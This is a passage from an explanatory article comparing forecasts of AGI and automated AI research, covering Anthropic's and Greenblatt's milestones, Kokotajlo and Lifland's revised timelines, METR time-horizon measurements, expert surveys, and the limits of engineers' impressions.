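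People could also still disagree about the forecast after its window closes on 20 January, because "most" could mean most tasks or most hours. If an engineer's week consists of 30 half-hour tasks and 3 eight-hour tasks, an agent that can do only the short ones does 91% of the tasks but only 38% of the hours. By either measure, the evidence up to September falls short of "end to end". People still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI, and Anthropic said Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development.

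The forecast most relevant to AGI is Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", which appeared in its advice to the US government in March 2025. The same month, its chief executive, Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners were two, three or maybe four years away, and that he was 70% or 80% confident. That means 2027 to 2029, so the company's official forecast was at the early end of his public estimate.

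Anthropic gave no intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt worked some out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He thought that for powerful AI to exist by March 2027, AI should make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and 5 times as fast by September. By September, agents should also usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. AI would have to automate research engineering completely by December.

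The March milestone was nearly met, since Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times in spring 2026. The September milestone was not close to being met. OpenAI's "research intern", announced that month, did tasks of a few days under human direction. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model until January 2027, which leaves almost no time for a much stronger model by early 2027.

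Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance and expects it to be clearly wrong by July 2027. He reconstructed the milestones himself, and Anthropic never agreed to them. A sudden breakthrough could also let progress catch up with the forecast, though he thinks such breakthroughs happen about once a decade in AI.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026, from recent benchmark results, that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters with strong track records made a similar mistake. In early May, the best of them predicted that METR's longest 80% time horizon would be three to four hours at the end of the year, according to gentic.news (2026), which relays a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

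That only just reaches the low end of their range, but it came more than seven months early. Anthropic had announced the model a month before the forecast, so the forecasters misjudged what an existing model could do, apart from any error about future progress. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for the 50% horizon proved wrong almost as quickly.

Sceptics' forecasts can also be hard to prove wrong because they are loosely worded. Andrej Karpathy said that agents would take about another decade to work properly, and a few months later he changed his mind about coding agents. His forecast arguably failed within months if he meant agents that write good code most of the time, but it is too early to judge if he meant agents that can replace an employee, which requires much more.

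In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt says he underestimated AI agents on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected agents to manage such tasks at about 4 times the length METR's measurements suggested. The factor now seems to be about 20, and he thinks it could be well over 100.

He hadn't fully allowed for both advantages of easy checking that Kahn described. Easy checking helps in training the model, and it lets the finished agent correct its own work, so a bad decision delays the project but doesn't ruin it. When only the company can check a result, the agent can't correct itself in this way. Greenblatt thinks that loss matters more than any further difficulty in checking.

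Greenblatt estimates that agents' time horizons are two or three times shorter on ordinary engineering tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. So experts can badly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that AI won't soon take over whole jobs.

### How structured forecasters changed their minds

In January 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered this to 15% in August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), then raised it to about 26% in April 2026.

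Greenblatt made the August reduction because AI hadn't advanced as quickly as he had thought it might. He had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a very fast year, with models reaching eight-hour tasks by the summer. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he found no very large jumps. He calculated that models would have to double their time horizon every 96 days to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and gave that a 25% chance. Even if they did, he expected more than a year to pass before AI could do all research engineering.

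He predicted a doubling time of about 170 days instead. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes, that rate gives about 7.5 hours by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although the interval around that estimate was wide enough to include 7.5 hours.

By April he had changed his mind, partly because Opus 4.5, its OpenAI rival, and the models that followed had exceeded his expectations. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. In addition, he had built his own harness and given agents two programming projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth, though the code quality was low and they made some poor decisions about what to do first.

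His update therefore combines published measurements with his own experience as a skilled programmer. Outsiders can't check that experience, because he doesn't say what the projects were. He also reports that the agents' judgement in the same experiments was often poor and was improving much more slowly than their other skills, which is evidence against short timelines.

Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts in the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They give four main reasons:

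1. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon data.
2. The data now included newer models, among them Opus 4.6.
3. Both forecasters had adopted shorter doubling times, in Kokotajlo's case 4 months instead of 5.5.
4. Kokotajlo lowered the bar. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year.

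The first two reasons are data. The revised doubling times are a judgement about data, and the lower bar is an impression. A simple calculation shows roughly how much the impression mattered. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026 and assumes a constant doubling time:

| Length of task required | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
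| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.3 | October 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.3 | March 2030 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.7 | September 2029 |

The faster doubling brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower bar brings it forward by another 6, so the impression behind the lower bar accounts for about a quarter of the change. Lifland's forecast supports this, because it moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's even though the group doesn't report that Lifland lowered the bar.

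Even the earliest date in the table is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. The rest of the difference comes from his assumption that horizons will grow faster over time, because each doubling gets easier and AI helps with the research. A reader who rejects that assumption has to accept a later date, even if every measurement is correct. In August 2025, Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that easier doublings would make horizons grow twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend before models could reliably do month-long tasks. Greenblatt gave it 10% to 15%.

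Later in the year, Wiblin reviewed the evidence for the podcast *80,000 Hours* and brought his forecast forward by about a year. In January, he had published an explanation of why experts expected AGI later than before, which he calls possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever released. By July, he considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He cited useful agents, AI companies' revenue and Mythos Preview as evidence for an earlier date. The growth of METR's time horizons didn't change his forecast, because it had continued as he expected.

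Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, who wrote in March that forecasts of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends" because strong quantitative signs against an early arrival had disappeared. That is a good reason to stop ruling out 2028, but it isn't positive evidence that AGI will arrive by then.

### Current forecasts

Surveys and forecasting sites give later dates than most of these individuals, partly because their milestones are harder. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and its dates below are from July 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, before coding agents were in common use.

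| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Programming only |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Programming only |
| Cotra | A company would sooner lose all its human AI researchers than go back to 2020's AI | Early 2030 | AI research only |
| Greenblatt | Much the same as Cotra's | Early 2031 | Mostly ignores government action to slow AI |
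| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all human cognitive abilities | About 2030 | – |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", one system that passes several set tests | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus | "General AI", with harder tests that include assembling a model car | October 2032 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | If AGI arrives before 2100 |
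| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050 | If AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | If science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | Same |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its median expert gives that an 80% chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

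The two dates from AI Impacts are 69 years apart, although machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. The wording of the questions apparently affected the answers as much as the respondents' expectations about the technology did. The date for all tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Such unstable answers are a poor basis for choosing between 2035 and 2050, but they show that few researchers in 2023 considered AGI within five years likely.

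### What engineers know that other forecasters don't

None of these forecasts comes from a survey of working software engineers as a separate group. METR surveyed technical workers, including 87 software engineers, but about the value of their work, not about AGI. So this evidence doesn't show what share of engineers expects AGI within a few years. The impression that many do comes from individual posts.

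Engineers noticed the change in coding agents before most forecasters acted on it. Many of their posts about it appeared in December 2025. Greenblatt says he changed his estimates mainly in February, and Kokotajlo and colleagues published theirs in April. A forecaster who took the programmers seriously at once could have updated a few months earlier.

People who use agents all day also learn about failures that a score doesn't show. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a long task, and that better instructions and a better harness largely fixed this. He couldn't fix the agents' poor judgement this way. This kind of experience helps predict which programming tasks agents will take over next.

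It is much less reliable for facts about a whole company. An Anthropic employee said at a 2025 conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Greenblatt considers plainly false. An engineer on one of the teams that had reached 90% could easily have believed it. Engineers also misjudge how much time AI saves them, even on their own tasks.

Engineers have no special knowledge of other people's jobs, and the evidence on how well AI does those jobs is mixed. On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, graders prefer the human expert's work to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, according to Wiblin. But the graders are now AI models, and each task is clearly defined, unlike the work of running a business. The company Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no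 way to cook. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

New cafés run by people often fail too, so the losses are weak evidence. The strange orders and forgotten deadlines are more informative because they show weaknesses that a programmer with a good set of tests would rarely encounter.

Software engineers also learn little about the supply of chips from their daily work. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be using a huge share of the world's chip production by 2030. Companies then couldn't keep expanding their computing power by taking chips from other uses, and progress might slow. If AGI hasn't arrived by that point, it could take many years longer.

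Employers' interests make the public claims harder to weigh. Anthropic sells coding agents, and predictions of rapid automation attract customers and investors. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, argued that people should listen to Amodei because he has the best coding tool. The tool gives Amodei better information but also a stronger motive to exaggerate. Greenblatt trusts specific claims in Anthropic's system cards but not Amodei's offhand remarks, because system cards go through more checks. He also notes that exaggeration hurts Anthropic, which needs the public to believe its warnings about dangerous AI.

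Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to company researchers who privately expect automation sooner than they do, because if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. If the chance of hearing such predictions were 95% when automation is coming by 2029 and 80% when it isn't, hearing them would multiply the odds of automation by that date by only about 1.2, while hearing none would divide the odds by 4.
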